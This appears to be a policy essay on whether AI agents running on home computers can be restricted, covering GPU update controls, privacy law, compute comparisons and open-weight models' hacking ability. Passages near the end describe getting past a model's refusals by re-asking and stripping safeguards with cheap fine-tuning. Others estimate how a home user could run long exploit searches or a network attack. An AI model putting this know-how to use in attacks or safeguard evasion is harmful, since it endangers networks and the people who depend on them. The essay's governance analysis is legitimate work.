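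Sony's PlayStation 3 shows how a manufacturer can press owners to accept an update. In 2010 a Sony update removed the option to install Linux on the console. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost access to Sony's online network and to new games that required it. A graphics card maker has less to withhold than a console maker does. Within a year of the update, hackers had worked out the key Sony used to sign software. Owners also sued, and Sony later settled.

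Even owners who don't object may be slow to update. In November 2026, 20 per cent of Steam users surveyed still ran Windows 10, a year after Microsoft ended regular support for it. An American rule would also have to reach people abroad, and 22 per cent of those surveyed used Steam in simplified Chinese.

### Ordinary processors

An update that worked on every graphics card would still not affect models that run on the main processor. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, fits in the system memory of a 32 GB computer. Even on an older machine that reads its memory at only 50 GB/s, the model could generate up to about 30 tokens per second, enough to work through many jobs overnight if the harness keeps its cache.

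In November, 37 per cent of Steam users had exactly 32 GB of system memory. That is 49 to 74 million people by the same method as before, or roughly 7 to 16 times as many as have a 24 GB card. Some people have both, so the two figures can't be added together.

A rule that covered main processors would reach almost every computer. I-Connect007's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) reports that manufacturers shipped 65 million PC processors in one quarter. At that rate, five years of sales come to 1.3 billion. Most of these computers have too little memory to run a capable agent today, but the controls would have to be in place before smaller models made that possible. A main processor also runs everything else on the machine, so a faulty control could stop people from working or reading their own files.

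### Registration, buy-backs and resale

Governments could ask owners to register powerful machines, as some countries do with guns. Shops could record new sales, but nobody has a list of who owns the cards already sold, and someone who planned to break the rule would have little reason to come forward. Steam surveys its users' hardware, but taking part is voluntary. If a law made the survey compulsory, a user could remove Steam from the computer that runs the agent.

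A buy-back would take machines out of use without monitoring anyone. Buying every 24 GB card in the Steam estimate at $2,000 each, roughly the price of a new RTX 5080, would cost between $6 billion and $21 billion. Buying the 12 and 16 GB cards at $500 each would add $25 billion to $39 billion. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract people who no longer wanted their cards, while those who valued them for running agents would be the last to sell.

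Limits on resale would be easier to enforce, because much of the second-hand trade goes through a few large websites. They might stop a new user from buying an uncontrolled card cheaply, but they would not stop current owners from using the cards they have. They could also keep old cards in use, since someone who upgrades and can't sell the old card may put it in a second computer.

### Privacy, law and public acceptance

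Apple's attempt to scan photos on people's phones shows how strongly the public can react to monitoring of private devices, even for a widely supported purpose. In August 2021, Apple announced that before uploading a photo to iCloud, an iPhone would turn it into a short code and compare that code with the codes of known child sexual abuse images. Apple's staff would be able to look at the matching photos only once an account had about 30 matches.

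More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Many critics feared that governments would demand the same check for political material. Researchers also soon produced harmless pictures that had the same code as a different image. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan.

Monitoring for agents would be harder to justify than Apple's plan. Apple planned to scan for material that is illegal in most countries, and owners could have avoided the scan by not storing their photos in iCloud. A check for agents would constantly monitor lawful programs on the owner's machine, and it would often mistake a chatbot for an agent.

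Manufacturers may also resist. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He compared built-in controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s that would have let officials decrypt calls. China's internet regulator had just questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, so the company had a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers. Reber did accept optional software under the customer's control, and by November 2026 Nvidia was planning to require location checks from some foreign cloud companies, but both steps fall far short of accepting an off-switch in a gaming card.

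American courts give the home strong protection against government monitoring. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point a heat camera at a house where they suspected someone was growing marijuana. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that a city carried out a search when it collected household electricity readings every 15 minutes. The court allowed the collection because the city used the data to run its electricity supply, not to prosecute anyone. A graphics card that reported what its owner was running would reveal far more than either method, and the purpose would be enforcement.

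European law generally requires consent before anyone reads information from a person's device, unless the reading is necessary for a service the person has asked for. Governments can create exceptions, but these must be necessary and proportionate. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications. A limit that worked entirely inside the card and reported nothing would avoid many of these privacy rules. It would still take away something the owner had paid for, so governments that imposed it on machines people already own might have to compensate them.

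Some supporters of controls on AI hardware would leave out home computers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends clearly exempting consumer-scale computing, partly to protect privacy. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, supports hardware controls as an alternative to restricting open models, but lists existing hardware and civil liberties among the problems a transition would have to solve.

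### The case for acting early

Manufacturers ship about 47 million graphics cards without hardware controls every year. Most of them replace older cards, so delaying controls mainly makes the uncontrolled cards newer and better. If cards last five years on average, each year of delay also raises the number of uncontrolled cards in use at any later date by 22 per cent. If every new card had controls from 2029, a quarter of the cards in use in 2036 would have none, compared with 45 per cent if the controls started in 2032.

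This is a good reason to begin research early, since it is relatively inexpensive and could save years. Governments could go further and require manufacturers to include a control that stays off until a later law activates it. If it were never needed, most owners would notice no difference. But a dormant control could still contain a flaw that lets an attacker disable the machine, and buyers would have to trust every future government with it.

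The argument for early installation also depends on designers knowing what to install. They could design a chip to prove its identity or limit its total computation, but nobody has a design that recognises an agent. If manufacturers chose the wrong function in 2029, the replacement period would have to start again when a better one was ready.

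## How much does a restriction lose if it misses personal machines?

A restriction that misses personal machines can still cover most AI work, because data centres run far more agents and stronger models. How much missing them matters depends on what the restriction is for. A limit on commercial use would lose little. A ban on agents above a certain level of ability might work for a year or two, and longer only if developers stopped publishing models that strong. A ban on all autonomous agents would fail, because people can already run them at home.

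### One card against a data centre

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's recent data-centre chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open model. In the main example, each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The table compares the results with an RTX 5090 running Qwen3.8-27B at 4.5 bits on requests of the same size, using the speeds assumed earlier.

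| | Parameters in the model | Output tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090, one request at a time | 27 billion | 4.5 million |
| One RTX 5090, 16 requests at once | 27 billion | 10 million |
| One rack of 72 GB200 chips | 1 trillion | 35 billion |
| All GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 | 1 trillion | 1.7 quadrillion |

Running 16 requests at once only doubles the card's output, because the card spends almost two minutes processing the 16 prompts and less than half a minute generating the answers. The rack produces as much text as 3,400 such cards while running a far larger model.

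Steam users own an estimated 3 to 11 million cards with 24 GB of memory. If every one of them matched the RTX 5090 and ran all day, together they would generate 2 to 6 per cent as many tokens as the data-centre chips in the last row. Their combined memory bandwidth would be equal to 8 to 28 per cent of the total for AI chips shipped since 2022, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts at about 70 million TB/s. But data centres generate more text per unit of bandwidth, because each read of the weights serves many users at once.

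Agents use a lot of computing capacity. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford finding that agentic coding takes about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code. A 24 GB card can hold one long agent session, so the Steam cards could run 3 to 11 million agents at once. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could hold 33 to 171 million agents running on leading models, or billions running on efficient open ones.

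A single company can also direct its machines to one purpose. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. All the 24 GB cards on Steam come to roughly 1 to 3.5 million, but they belong to millions of people.

The most serious agent incidents of 2026, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, involved closed models in data centres. The developers don't publish the sizes of these models, but the models are probably far too large for a home machine.

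### Does longer reasoning favour large operators?

If recent models are better mainly because they spend more computing on each answer, a downloaded model is worth less to someone with only one graphics card. The philosopher Toby Ord tested the premise in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model he assumes it was built from.

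Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its output and estimated the score it would get if it wrote no more than the older model. He attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to better training, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain from training | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
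| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so each answer took up to 30 times as much computing. Developers can't easily avoid this extra computing by doing more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in computing at the time of use takes about 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning.

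Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of it. Having the weights then matters less, because the owner still has to pay for the computing. He concludes that open-weight models would become somewhat less useful and somewhat less dangerous.

His evidence comes from one pair of models and three tests with definite answers, and other researchers dispute how widely it applies. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that costs have risen partly because models now take on larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their METR time horizon for about 3 per cent of the human cost, and that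 this share has not risen as the models improved.

Inference costs also fall quickly once a capability exists. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the decline at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. At 80 tokens per second, an RTX 5090 would take about six days to generate 43 million tokens and 17 hours to generate 5 million. But a 27B model may not be able to solve those problems in any amount of time, and Epoch AI suspects that a model below some size can't be a strong general agent however well it is trained.

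A large operator's advantage in ability is also smaller than its advantage in computing. On Ord's charts, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points until the score nears its maximum. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern mathematically. A rack with 3,400 times the output of one card is about three and a half tenfold increases ahead. That lead might decide whether a model can solve a very hard problem, but would make little difference on a job the home model already does well.

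### When one agent is enough

Someone who wants to break into one company, or obtain one piece of dangerous information, doesn't need thousands of agents. Ord accepts that longer reasoning could make this kind of misuse easier, since more models could be capable enough if the user used enough computing power on a few important tasks.

A home user can do this by waiting. Suppose a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens and the user uses 10,000 times as many on one problem. An RTX 5090 could generate those 10 million tokens in about 35 hours if it produced them one after another, or in roughly three hours if it ran 16 short attempts at once at half its theoretical speed. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a correct one, and Ord notes that current methods stop improving at some point. Software exploits suit this approach because the attacker can test whether they work.

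Some harms don't require a difficult breakthrough. The phishing and fake-image campaigns that Puri simulated need so little computing that a home machine's low speed would do little to hinder them.

Several owners can also pool their home machines, though this works better for running many modest agents than one very strong one. If 1,000 owners each run a separate agent, they get about 1,000 times the output of one owner, because the agents barely need to communicate. Pooling machines over the internet to run one larger model works much less well, as DwarfStar's test with two laptops showed.

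### How soon the strongest abilities could reach a home

One capable agent could do serious harm by hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested them in a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older, but usually stalled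 after about step 11. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models at hacking. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network could be harder to attack.

Both open models are far too large for a gaming card, but a 2-bit version of GLM-5.2 runs on two linked 128 GB laptops. AISI allowed each attack 100 million tokens. If most of those were earlier history that stayed in the cache, as in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, the run would involve about 830 model calls and take about five hours at the speeds DwarfStar measured on the two laptops. Those measurements used short texts, but a run at a third of the speed would still finish within a day. Compression might be a bigger problem than the wait, and nobody has published results from AISI's tests on the 2-bit version.

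A single gaming card faces a second delay while developers fit the same ability into a smaller model. Osman's forecast implies about 17 months for a model the size of GLM-5.2, which would bring the total lag behind closed models to 21 to 24 months. General benchmarks suggest a shorter lag of 6 to 12 months. A year or two is therefore a reasonable but rough estimate for hacking ability.

The gap could also widen again. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When AISI tested those two models in April 2026, it found some of the largest advances it had seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at developing exploits.

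### Three kinds of restriction

A ban on the most capable agents loses little at first, because the strongest models are closed or too large to run in most homes. Pooling home machines doesn't weaken the ban much either. But if the law prohibits agents above a fixed level of ability and developers keep publishing better models, home machines will probably be able to run prohibited agents within a year or two. A worldwide halt to the development of stronger models would hold up better, because it would also cut off the supply of stronger open ones. Most proposals for strict limits exempt small holdings of chips, and such a halt is one condition under which that exemption makes sense. A halt in the United States alone would not meet that condition, since GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies.

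A ban on all autonomous agents fails immediately if it misses personal machines, because each agent running at home breaks it, however many more run in data centres. If one in 1,000 owners of a 24 GB card ignored the ban, there would be 3,000 to 11,000 illegal agents. The ban could still cut the total number sharply by closing commercial services, so it might achieve a narrower aim, such as slowing the automation of jobs. But it would also give people a new reason to run agents at home, where nobody monitors them. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative tend to make people hide their use, and cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

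A limit on commercial use loses the least if it misses personal machines. Businesses keep accounts, sign contracts and employ people who can report them, so a regulator doesn't need to inspect their chips. Large companies also can't easily replace a data centre with home hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day, with 25 times as much input. One RTX 5090 could serve two or three of them, so the company would need around 34,000 cards. The arguments about single agents and rising ability matter less here, because one illegal agent in a small office does not defeat a rule about how industries operate. Small firms could still evade the limit, since one card under a desk can serve several heavy users.

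### Controls that don't depend on the chip

A developer's strongest control is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. It can test the model first, delay its release or keep it closed. Once the weights have been downloaded, AISI notes, nobody can withdraw the copies or monitor their use. Safeguards trained into the model offer little lasting protection. Gomes cites research that weakened them with as few as ten training examples, for under $0.20, though the same attack worked on a closed model that customers could fine-tune. When V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

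Download sites can make models harder to find. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and it could remove dangerous ones or check who downloads them. Kembery recommends more attention to this kind of access control. Removing a file doesn't delete the copies people already have, but it can cut them off from later improvements, compressed versions and adapters. They can also share their copies, since a compressed 27B model takes up about 15 GB and fits on an ordinary USB stick.

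Online services can restrict what a model does after someone downloads it. An agent needs accounts to send emails, buy things or rent servers, and providers can limit new accounts, slow down bulk activity or require a person to confirm a payment. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes controls inside a model, while controls on outside platforms can survive it. These checks are much weaker when an agent uses its owner's accounts through an ordinary browser, because its clicks can look like the owner's. They also can't stop an agent from writing malicious software offline, and stricter checks would inconvenience every human user.

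Legal liability also applies to what people do with a model. Gomes points out that the EU's revised product liability rules can hold a business responsible if it deploys a modified model that causes harm. Criminal law can also reach private users, but only after investigators have identified them.

Better defences protect against an attack wherever the model runs. AISI describes the 4 to 7 months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws. Large operators also have the computing power to search far more code than an attacker with one graphics card can. But a fix protects only those who install it, and can't prevent a fraud that works by persuading someone to send money.
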